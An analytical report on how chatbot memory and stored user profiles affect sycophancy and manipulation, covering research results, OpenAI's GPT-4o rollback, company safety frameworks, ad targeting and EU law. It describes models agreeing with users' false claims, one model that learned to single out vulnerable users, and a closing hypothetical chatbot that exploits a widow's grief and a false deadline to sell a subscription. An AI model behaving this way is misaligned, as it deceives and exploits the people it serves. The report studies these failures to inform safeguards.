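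The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI also said that memory had increased sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

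The checks before release did not prevent the failure. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But user approval is a poor test for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to please users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

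OpenAI's fix is evidence about the source of the problem. The company first changed the hidden instructions as a quick partial remedy, then restored the earlier version of the model. It did not need to delete the memories saved about users. If stored information about individuals had been the main cause, restoring the earlier version would have helped much less.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison that isolates the user ratings or the memory. Its account also describes a model that was too agreeable with people in general, not one that singled out the vulnerable. (The unusually persuasive GPT-4o in the UK experiments was an earlier version, from March, which the account does not discuss.)

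A model needs to know a user's opinion to agree with it, but the user's latest message usually contains it, so switching off memory would not have made this model safe.

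## Testing the effects of stored profiles and memory

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or collected the profile. A product's memory feature builds a profile automatically from what the user types and keeps adding to it. Researchers have tested how memory affects a model's replies by asking the same question with different stored material. They have tested how it affects people by giving some of them an assistant with memory and others one without it.

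### How memory works

A memory system extracts facts from a conversation, stores them, later retrieves some or all of them, and inserts them into the context of a new conversation.

The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues used a simple form of memory. After each session, a model summarised what it had learned about the user and what the two had discussed. The model was instructed to include details, such as fond childhood memories of eating fondue rather than just a liking for fondue. From the second session on, it merged each new conversation into the existing summary.

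A system with more stored material may have to choose what to retrieve. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, by giving each a chat history and then listing the memories it retrieves above a new question. MemOS and Zep searched their stores for memories that matched the question, while Mem0, as set up for this test, returned everything it had stored.

Mistakes at any of these steps can mislead someone investigating a manipulative reply. If extraction garbles a fact, the model receives a profile that is partly wrong. If the search finds nothing, the model has no stored information about the user even though memory is switched on. An investigator therefore needs to see the text that the system inserted as well as the user's memory setting.

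The inserted text usually contains instructions as well as facts. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, uses a template with instructions to act as the user's friend and to use the memories to make the reply "personalized and engaging". With memory on, models used more deferential and agreeable wording, whatever the user's background. The stored facts may have caused this, but so may the instruction to be engaging.

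Comparing memory on with memory off therefore measures several things at once:

on − off = (right memories − wrong memories) + (wrong memories − instructions alone) + (instructions alone − off)

The first bracket is the value of having the right person's details, as in the persuasion experiments. The second is the effect of having anyone's details, and the third is the effect of telling a model to personalise when it has no details to use. The persuasion experiments combined the second and third. No study has measured all three, but two have measured parts of the sum.

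### The same question after different profiles

Stored information about a user can make a model agree with them when it shouldn't. *PersistBench* (2026) defines *memory-induced sycophancy* as a failure in which a user's stored beliefs or traits influence the answer to a question that calls for a neutral, factual reply. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentioned cases where memory had increased sycophancy, but gave no numbers.

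In October 2026, researchers at Meta published *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for 953 fictional people, each with a one-paragraph profile. Every message made a claim and pressed for agreement, for instance through flattery, hostility or an emotional appeal. The researchers labelled the claims in advance so that they could count *inappropriate agreement*, meaning a reply that endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Another language model graded the replies and matched human judgements on 92% of 398 test items.

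Each model answered the same messages after 13 different contexts. The table shows how seven of these contexts changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message alone.

| Context before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The right person's profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
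| 32,000 tokens of the right person's conversations | +1.70 |
| 32,000 tokens of another person's conversations | +2.2 |
| The right profile, then maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| The right profile, then the right person's conversations | +3.53 |

The 0.35-point effect of a mismatched profile is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The right profile outperformed the mismatched one by 6.6 points, so nearly the whole effect depended on having the right person's details. The effect of individual information was much clearer here than in the persuasion experiments.

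Two features of the design probably enlarged the effect. For the mismatched profile, the researchers picked someone as different as possible from the user in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity, whereas a random stranger would have had more in common with the user. They also wrote each message for a particular fictional person, so the right profile was unusually likely to suit the question. In real use, a memory that someone keeps a dairy herd is irrelevant to most of what that person asks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and don't offer it as an estimate of the effect in ordinary use.

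The right profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by very different amounts, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. All the models received the same profiles, so these differences must come from how developers built and trained them. A stored profile that makes almost no difference in one assistant could be a serious problem in another. (None of the 14 is among today's leading models.)

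The message itself also mattered. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. This gap is nearly three times the effect of the profile, and switching off memory would not change it. The two groups of messages made different claims, however, so openness may not account for the whole gap.

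If models were using profiles to find people who want to be agreed with, the effect should be larger when the profile describes such a person. In an unplanned analysis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored how strongly each profile suggested a wish for validation. A score one standard deviation higher increased the profile's effect on the odds of inappropriate agreement by only about 7%. These models had not been trained on users' approval in the way that taught Williams and colleagues' model to single out vulnerable users.

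### Conversations and distance

Past conversations had a different effect from profiles. Another person's conversations raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.2 points, slightly more than the 1.7 points from the user's own, so facts about the user can't explain the increase. Length can't explain it either, because the same amount of maths and science text lowered the rate. The most likely cause is that the conversations are chatty and personal. Even when only about 10% of the 32,000 tokens came from personal conversations and the rest was technical, the rate rose by 2.4 points.

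When given a user's chat history, these models can become more agreeable without exploiting information about that user. A tester could show this by swapping in a stranger's history, which would also make the models more agreeable.

The profile also had less effect when a lot of text separated it from the question. Its added effect fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 after 32,000 tokens of technical material, and to 1.82 after the same amount of the user's own conversations. Distance may weaken the profile's influence, and the user's conversations may make it redundant by supplying the same facts. Redundancy probably does not fully explain the larger drop, because another person's conversations, which contained different facts, lowered the effect to 2.8 points.

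A product that inserts stored memories at the start of every new chat puts them close to the user's first question, where the profile had the most influence in this test. Testing memory only at the end of a long conversation could therefore underestimate its effect.

### Why the effects of training and profiles are hard to compare

In the same paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues look for the origins of sycophancy in training. Developers often train models on people's choices between two replies, and a common theory is that people choose the reply that agrees with them. The researchers graded how agreeable the replies were in three public collections of such choices. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members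 of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.

Much of this preference for agreeable replies was harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user was wrong, the results differed between collections. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. A developer could therefore reduce the pressure towards sycophancy by choosing different raters or rebalancing the examples.

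Developers also use language models as judges and give them a *rubric* that sets out what to reward. The researchers searched 3,602 values and picked 20 likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus turned each value into a rubric without being told about sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

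For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the second group 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference had been 1.66 points at step 500, so longer training might have widened it. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

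The figures of 2.95 and 6.97 points don't show that profiles matter more than twice as much as training, because they measure different things. The 2.95 points are the gap between two opposite rubrics for values selected to produce an effect, in one small model whose training stopped while the gap was still growing. The 6.97 points are the average difference between having a profile and having none, across 14 finished models. The figures for human choices are even less comparable, because they describe which replies people preferred, and nobody trained a model on those choices for this study.

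The paper's comparison between models gives a better hint about the importance of training. With no profile or conversation in the context, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This variation comes entirely from differences between the models, including their size and training, and is far larger than the average effect of a profile.

### Memories from two weeks of real use

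Fictional people may be easier to model than real ones. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary queries over two weeks. Each student asked an average of 90 questions, on topics including coursework, recipes, travel and money. The researchers then used a language model to condense each student's conversations into a memory profile, processing 5,000 tokens at a time.

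They tested five models on ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as whether the writer had been wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives each model's rate without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, from adding a student's conversations or memory profile.

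| Model | No context | Own conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT-5.1's result shows that memory doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, although its sycophancy rate was already 41% without any context. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish after 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers excluded those cases.

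For Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile can't have contained more information about the student than the full conversations did. But the researchers inserted it with a prompt that asked for personalisation, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may affect sycophancy more than the user's information does. Two other results fit this explanation. In the two models for which the researchers measured it, how well the model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to its sycophancy. For some models, unrelated synthetic conversations about facts and writing had an effect (9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini) close to that of the student's own conversations.

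This seems to conflict with the Meta experiment, in which a profile had to belong to the right person. Every student's profile preceded the same ten requests, so most profiles probably had little to do with the quarrel in question, yet they had large effects. The instruction to personalise may explain the difference. Alternatively, the Meta researchers' mismatched profiles may have clashed so obviously with the messages that models ignored them, whereas any of the students could have written any of the ten requests. Giving each model another student's profile with the same instruction would help to decide between these explanations, but Jain and colleagues didn't test this.

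They did find one kind of sycophancy that depended on knowing the individual. Two models explained policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's conversations in the context, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. The conversations made no significant difference on average. But the better a model had inferred a student's politics, the more its explanations leaned toward that student's views, by up to half a point when the student rated the inference very accurate. The models used no memory feature or supplied profile, so this result supports the version of the manipulation claim in which a model infers what a reader is like from conversation. However, it is a correlation across a small group of students, and students whose politics are easy to infer may differ in other ways.

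Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because companies don't offer their products' memory features through the APIs researchers use. A commercial system may extract different facts or insert them with different instructions, and either difference could change the result considerably.

### From agreement to manipulation

Neither study measured whether a reply changed anyone's mind. The Meta experiment had no human readers, and the students rated explanations without reporting whether their opinions had changed. A model that wrongly reassures a user may strengthen a bad belief, or the user may discount the reassurance as flattery.

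A memory that makes a model more agreeable can hinder manipulation, because persuading a user to abandon an opinion requires challenging it. The danger is greater when the user is already inclined towards something harmful, such as cutting off a relative or making a reckless investment, because the model only has to endorse it. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the user believed beforehand, which way the model pushed, and whether the user would have done the same thing without the model.

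Even a change of mind would not prove manipulation, because memory can also make honest advice more relevant. For example, a model that remembers a user has diabetes might talk them out of a fasting diet. Neither study tested whether the model deceived users or exploited a weakness such as loneliness.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers

In a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues had participants talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, covering boundaries, old hurts and difficult conversations they needed to have. One group's chatbot had memory, another's had a survey profile, and a control group's started afresh each day. Both personalised groups gave the chatbot higher ratings than the control group did for how well it knew them.

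The researchers specified some of their analyses in advance and corrected them for the number of tests. They ran the others afterwards without correction, so these exploratory results are more likely to be flukes. The table shows how the personalised groups differed from the control group. An asterisk marks differences that reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile | Type of analysis |
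|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot (7-point scale) | +0.03 | +0.06 | Planned |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.12 | +0.17 | Planned |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.48* | +0.28 | Exploratory |
| Willingness to act on advice, first session (7-point scale) | −0.34* | −0.39* | Exploratory |

Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in every group, including the one whose chatbot remembered nothing. Repeated contact was therefore enough to increase closeness in this trial, though someone who grows attached to a chatbot over several days may credit its memory.

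In a test on the last day, the researchers asked participants to list uses for a paperclip and promised ten cents for each one that was physically possible, with a bonus if all of them were. (They later paid everyone the full amount.) An assistant offered 20 ideas, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more of the impossible ones. A few of the "impossible" uses are debatable, since a magnetised paperclip does work as a compass needle. More importantly, everyone saw the same prewritten list, so the test could detect greater trust in the assistant but not the effect of advice that exploited a person's details.

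The first session's result is the most useful for separating the effect of facts from that of instructions. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, only the instructions to personalise, and its users were still less willing than the control group to act on its advice. This difference measures the third bracket in the sum above, which is negative for this outcome. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the different instructions may be responsible. They also suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but the memory group's chatbot had no information about its users at that point. The survey group's chatbot had both a profile and the instructions, and its result was almost the same, so the profile itself may have added very little.

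Willingness to act on advice then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey group. A one-day experiment would have recorded only the initial reluctance. Five days is still short compared with the months or years people use these products. The trial could also easily have missed small effects, because the researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations and ended up with about 330.

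The chatbot was also meant to help users, and was instructed to avoid catastrophising or heightening the emotion in what they described. The trial therefore tests whether memory makes a well-behaved assistant more influential, and provides little evidence about an assistant whose operator has told it to sell or persuade.

### A month with and without memory

A longer trial had similar results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,028 British adults who talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers gave the model daily and weekly summaries of earlier conversations as memory and told it to use them.

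The researchers also varied how strongly the model encouraged a relationship with the user. They added a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's activations to make it warmer and more personal, or cooler and more formal. Like a difference in training, steering changes how a model behaves without giving it any information about the user. The trial therefore allows a direct comparison between the effects of providing information about the user and changing the model itself.

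Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It shifted people's view of the model from tool toward friend by 2.98 points on a 100-point scale, and made AI seem more conscious by 4.53 points. The warmer versions raised the same two measures by 14.48 and 11.01 points compared with the cooler ones, and made people 6.04 points sadder when the week's conversations ended.

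A user's feeling that a chatbot knows them well is weak evidence that it has stored anything about them. Among participants whose model had no memory, those given a warm version rated its personalisation 13.2 points higher than those given a cool one. Warmth also increased sycophancy without any personal information. On a standard test, the rate rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting tested to 88.6% at the warmest.

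These comparisons come from a single model. The researchers also chose how strongly to steer it, and a weaker vector would have made memory look relatively more important. As in the DeepMind trial, the model received the memories and the instruction to use them together. Kirk and colleagues also measured the model's influence on participants through weekly discussions of moral dilemmas and charitable donations. They left those results, which will be more relevant to manipulation than any in the published paper, for a separate paper.

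### Disclosures that become memories

Memory may also lead people to reveal more. In a planned analysis from the DeepMind trial, participants in all groups rated the intimacy of their conversations similarly. But in an exploratory analysis, a model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in what people wrote, and the count grew about 60% faster per session with memory than without it. The difference in average count was small (3.34 with memory, 3.04 without) and narrowly missed significance after correction.

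If the effect is real, it could reinforce itself. The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences, which the next day's summary could include, and a fuller summary might encourage further disclosures. Opinions and experiences are also more useful than age or occupation for predicting what someone thinks about a related subject. After a year, a memory built this way could hold far more about a person than any profile in the experiments, so the small effects found there may not apply to it. The growth may also level off soon, as people run out of things they are willing to say. Five days of data can't distinguish these possibilities.

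A longer experiment could separate the effect of stored information from the effect of the trust that users build up. Participants would use an assistant with memory for several months. Researchers would then randomly give the model a person's real memories, a plausible invented set, or none for a final set of conversations, keeping its instructions the same. If the model lost influence without the real memories, the stored information was responsible. If it kept its influence, trust, habit or general persuasive skill was enough, and deleting the memories would not protect the user. Invented memories are better than a stranger's real ones, which could expose private facts.

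When a company replaces the model behind its assistant, the stored memories can stay, so a different model may later use them. A user may have confided in a model that barely responds to profiles, like Claude 4.6 Opus in the Meta experiment, and its successor may respond to the same text as strongly as GPT-4o Mini did.

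## Choosing safeguards for each source

A safeguard against manipulation usually removes only one of the things a model needs, such as facts about the user or a reason to influence them. Deleting a user's stored memories, for example, leaves an operator's instruction to sell in effect, and banning such instructions doesn't remove a tendency to flatter that the model learned in training.

| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
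|---|---|---|
| Inserting fewer memories | Stored facts that have nothing to do with the question | Stored beliefs about the question, and the current messages |
| Letting users inspect and delete memories | Facts the user notices and objects to | Facts the user thinks harmless, and the current messages |
| Keeping profiles out of factual questions | The profile's influence on factual answers | Opinions the user states in the question |
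| Changing what training rewards | A tendency to please or sway people | An operator's instruction to persuade |
| Restricting what operators may do with conversations | One commercial motive | Tendencies left by training |
| Filtering the training data | Some aggregate knowledge | Knowledge that somebody supplies in the context |

### Limiting which memories enter a conversation

*PersistBench*, published in February 2026, tests what happens when some of a user's stored memories should not affect the answer. It has 500 test cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories about an invented user.

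Of the cases, 200 test for *leakage*, where a model brings a memory from one part of someone's life into another where it doesn't belong. For example, a user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, and the memories mention a fear of deep water after a near-drowning. Models warned the user about the phobia. Another 200 cases test for sycophancy towards stored beliefs. In the last 100, the user asks for something that the model can only do well by using a memory, so a model can't get a good score by ignoring every memory.

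Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for the use of helpful memories. GPT-5.2 was the safest, with failure rates of 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to do so in only 2% of cases, but it failed in 87.5% of the sycophancy cases.

These rates are far higher than a user should expect in ordinary use. The researchers used an automated search to find memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was bad. With a single reply, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 36%. In roughly a fifth of the cases they both judged, the grading model and a human annotator disagreed about whether a reply had failed.

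The benchmark's controls are more informative than its headline rates. On a sample of 50 sycophancy cases, the researchers gave each model memories from a different, randomly chosen case. Failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The hidden instructions stayed the same, so most of the failures came from the content of the memories. With no memories, five models still failed about 30% of the time on average. That figure may be too high, because the grading model had access to the memories even when the model being tested did not.

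The researchers then tried two ways of filtering memories on five models. One scores how similar each memory is in meaning to the question and inserts only those that score high enough. The other has a second language model choose which memories to insert.

| Filter | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | about 20% |
| Strict similarity threshold | 0% | 14% | 97% |
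| Chosen by a second model | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict threshold works mainly by switching memory off. The second model keeps most of the benefit of memory but barely reduces sycophancy, probably because relevance is the wrong test for it. Suppose a user is convinced that gold is the only safe investment and asks how to save for retirement. The stored belief is highly relevant to the question, so a relevance filter will let it through. The filter would need to detect when a relevant memory shouldn't change the answer.

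Models can be instructed to draw that distinction. The best prompt in *PersistBench* came from an automated method that rewrote the instructions using examples of failures. It tells the model to use a memory that bears directly on the request, such as a dietary restriction, and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact. A cruder prompt that told models to ignore memories by default also reduced failures, but it reduced useful personalisation more. Most of the improvement from the better prompt came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro remained highly sycophantic, so developers can't assume a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

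### Changing what a memory system records

Filtering leaves the stored memories unchanged, but the June 2026 study *Recalling Too Well* found that much of the problem starts earlier, when the system selects what to store. For each of 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, the study generated a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a misconception about the subject. It then tested models on the original question with no context, after the full conversation, and with only the memories that a commercial system had extracted from that conversation. It counted how often a model that had been right with no context switched to the user's wrong answer.

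With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of the moral dilemmas. With memories from the three systems, it switched in 41.2% (Mem0), 34.3% (MemOS) and 18.1% (Zep). The rates were much lower on the science and medical questions, at 1.1% with the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with memories.

The researchers say the gap arises because extraction keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's reply. When the simulated assistant challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, while the rate with Mem0 hardly changed (43.7% to 42.1%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

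Memory also corrected some of the model's mistakes. When the model had been wrong about a moral dilemma and the user's stored view was right, memory corrected 72% to 87% of the wrong answers. The model followed the user's view whether it was right or wrong, so a safeguard that simply weakened the influence of memory would also lose these corrections.

The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0, the most sycophantic of the systems. To check whether the remedies made it worse at remembering facts, they used 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations.

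| Version of Mem0 | Switched, moral | Switched, science and medicine | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Recording the assistant's turns as well | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Replaced by a prose summary | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries cut the moral rate by more than two thirds, to 12.8%, without reducing recall, but that is still about twice the rate with the full conversation. Neither of the better remedies is ready for a product. To make Mem0 record the assistant's turns, the researchers relabelled them as the user's, and the system then often stored the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion. The summaries cannot update an old claim when a new one contradicts it, so they would probably get worse over months of use. Still, the result shows that a memory system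 can be made less sycophantic without reducing its recall. The filters in *PersistBench* made this look harder than it is, partly because they could only choose among existing memories.

Letting users inspect and delete the memories a system stores about them protects better against the exploitation of private facts than against sycophancy. A user may well delete a note about an illness or a divorce, so the model can no longer exploit it, but they have no reason to delete a note of a mistaken belief they think is true. Inspection also works only if the list of memories is complete. If a user deletes a memory but keeps the chat it came from, the system may extract it again.

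A product could also leave out the profile for factual questions and use it only for requests like meal plans, where the right answer depends on the person. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on its own. It should remove most of the added agreement that profiles cause, but users can still reveal their beliefs in the question itself, as in "Isn't it true that gold always holds its value?"

### What developers measure and reward

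To avoid another failure like the GPT-4o update, a developer can stop rewarding the model for users' approval, or balance that reward with one for accuracy. The developer can also test the model for manipulation before release, and these tests should include contexts that describe vulnerable users.

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they respond to any they find. Manipulation has an uncertain place in these frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version of the framework also tracked persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm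 and needs solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and calls the argument unpersuasive.

One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it was reasonable to handle the problem through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon. The UK experiments have since shown that researchers can measure persuasion well if they have tens of thousands of participants. Recruiting that many people before every release would be demanding, and the tests still wouldn't separate manipulation from honest argument.

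OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, again covers harmful manipulation. It defines three levels of danger each for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory", and OpenAI prefers to monitor products after release. OpenAI (2026) still describes the older framework, which omits persuasion, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

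Monitoring suits the examples OpenAI gives, influence operations and election interference, because such campaigns leave traces such as many accounts pushing the same line. It is less suited to detecting an assistant that exploits a single user's loneliness, because the evidence is a private conversation in which each reply may look kind.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes further and sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold, Google would have to build and test safeguards, make a written case that the model is safe enough, and have an internal body accept the remaining risk. That body may consider whether rival models are equally capable and less protected. The framework calls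 the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

In Google DeepMind's (2026) method for measuring manipulation, researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to material not written by AI or to a model steered either explicitly or only implicitly, and then measure attitudes and behaviour again. They also measure how often the model attempts manipulation and whether it succeeds. Comparing the two kinds of steering should help show how much manipulation depends on an operator's instructions. The published design doesn't vary the information the model has about the participant, so it can't show whether a profile would make manipulation worse.

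Anthropic, like OpenAI, divides the subject of manipulation between two documents. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. In the April 2026 version, a tendency to manipulate users matters only as evidence about whether a model might commit sabotage. On a page updated in July, Anthropic lists much the same thresholds and states that its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for legal purposes, covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced that framework in December 2025.

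OpenAI and Anthropic both cover manipulation in their documents for regulators but set no threshold for it in their voluntary ones. The most likely reason is that the EU's code of practice names manipulation as a risk companies have to assess. All three companies also look for harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes single incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that talks one lonely person into a subscription will never cause harm on that scale, so the rules for such a case have to come from elsewhere.

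### Conversations that select advertisements

An operator that sells advertising has a reason to influence users, and if it uses their conversations to target ads, it also has detailed information about each of them. The large companies have taken different positions on this and often revise their terms, so a claim about a particular conversation has to be based on the terms that applied that day.

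Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use what people said to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and advertisements on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It excluded conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects, and left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Users could turn personalisation off. The company said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that no ads would appear near subjects such as health, mental health or politics.

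Google said in December 2025 that its Gemini app had no ads and that the company had no plans to add any. Google was already placing ads in the AI-written parts of its search engine, where the query and the generated answer help determine which ads appear.

Choosing an advertisement to show beside an answer is very different from changing the answer. The user can see that someone has paid for the advertisement, and the model can answer without promoting anything. OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent therefore matters more for preventing manipulation than its promise about advertisers' access, but it is also harder for outsiders to check. They could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertising, then compare how often and how favorably the answers mention advertised products.

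But personal information may be most useful for choosing which message to show someone. An advertising system can learn from clicks and purchases which messages work on which people. The large gain from targeting in Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments relied on this kind of data. A user who turns personalisation off still gets advertisements matched to the current conversation, and what they type late at night may reveal more about their state of mind than any stored data.

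### What European law depends on

EU law addresses manipulation by regulating both how companies use personal data and how their systems affect people.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, belongs to the second group. Point (a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same requirements of material distortion and actual or likely significant harm. Both bans apply whether or not the system uses personal data. Fines can reach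 €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's guidelines on these bans, first published in February 2025, are not binding but show how the Commission interprets the bans. They count psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm, and they do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. They also cover systems that nobody meant to be manipulative, including one that learned manipulative techniques because people rated them highly during training. The ban can therefore apply, at least in principle, when a model's ability to manipulate comes from training.

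The general-purpose AI code of practice applies to the companies that build the most capable models, if they sign it. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Personal data can therefore contribute to the risk but isn't necessary for it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes a commitment by signatories to base decisions about development, release and use on whether such risks are acceptable. Signatories must also keep suitable safeguards in place throughout a model's life, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Following the code does not conclusively show that a company has complied with the EU AI Act.

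Data-protection law, by contrast, applies whether or not anyone is persuaded. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for *profiling*, which it defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests, health, economic situation or behaviour. People can ask for a copy of their data, have it erased in many circumstances, and stop profiling for direct marketing by objecting at any time. Data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation needs a stronger justification, usually explicit consent. Only the rule on fully automated decisions depends on effect, since it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant consequences.

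An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers dealings between businesses and consumers. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change what a consumer buys, whether or not they cause significant harm. It also lists practices that are always unfair, with no need to prove any effect.

| Rule | Does it require personal data? | Does it require an effect on people? |
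|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | No | Yes: distorted behaviour (as aim or result) and actual or likely significant harm |
| General-purpose AI code | No | A risk of large-scale harm is enough |
| GDPR rules on profiling | Yes | No, except for significant automated decisions |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No | A likely effect on a purchase, or none for listed practices |

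### A lonely user and a purchase

Suppose a company in the EU runs a companion chatbot and sells a premium plan for €60 a month. One user lives alone and talks to the chatbot most evenings. The company has given the model hidden instructions to sell the plan.

In one version of the case, the chatbot has a stored profile recording that the user's husband died in March, that she writes most after eleven at night, and that she stayed longer the last time the chatbot said it had missed her. It waits until late, mentions her husband, says it is afraid of losing her too, and adds that the half-price offer, which has no deadline, ends at midnight.

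The GDPR applies immediately. The company is profiling her for marketing, so it must stop if she objects. If the profile records or implies depression, the company probably needs her explicit consent. She also has a right to a copy of her data, which may contain the best evidence in the case, a note that a particular appeal had worked on her before.

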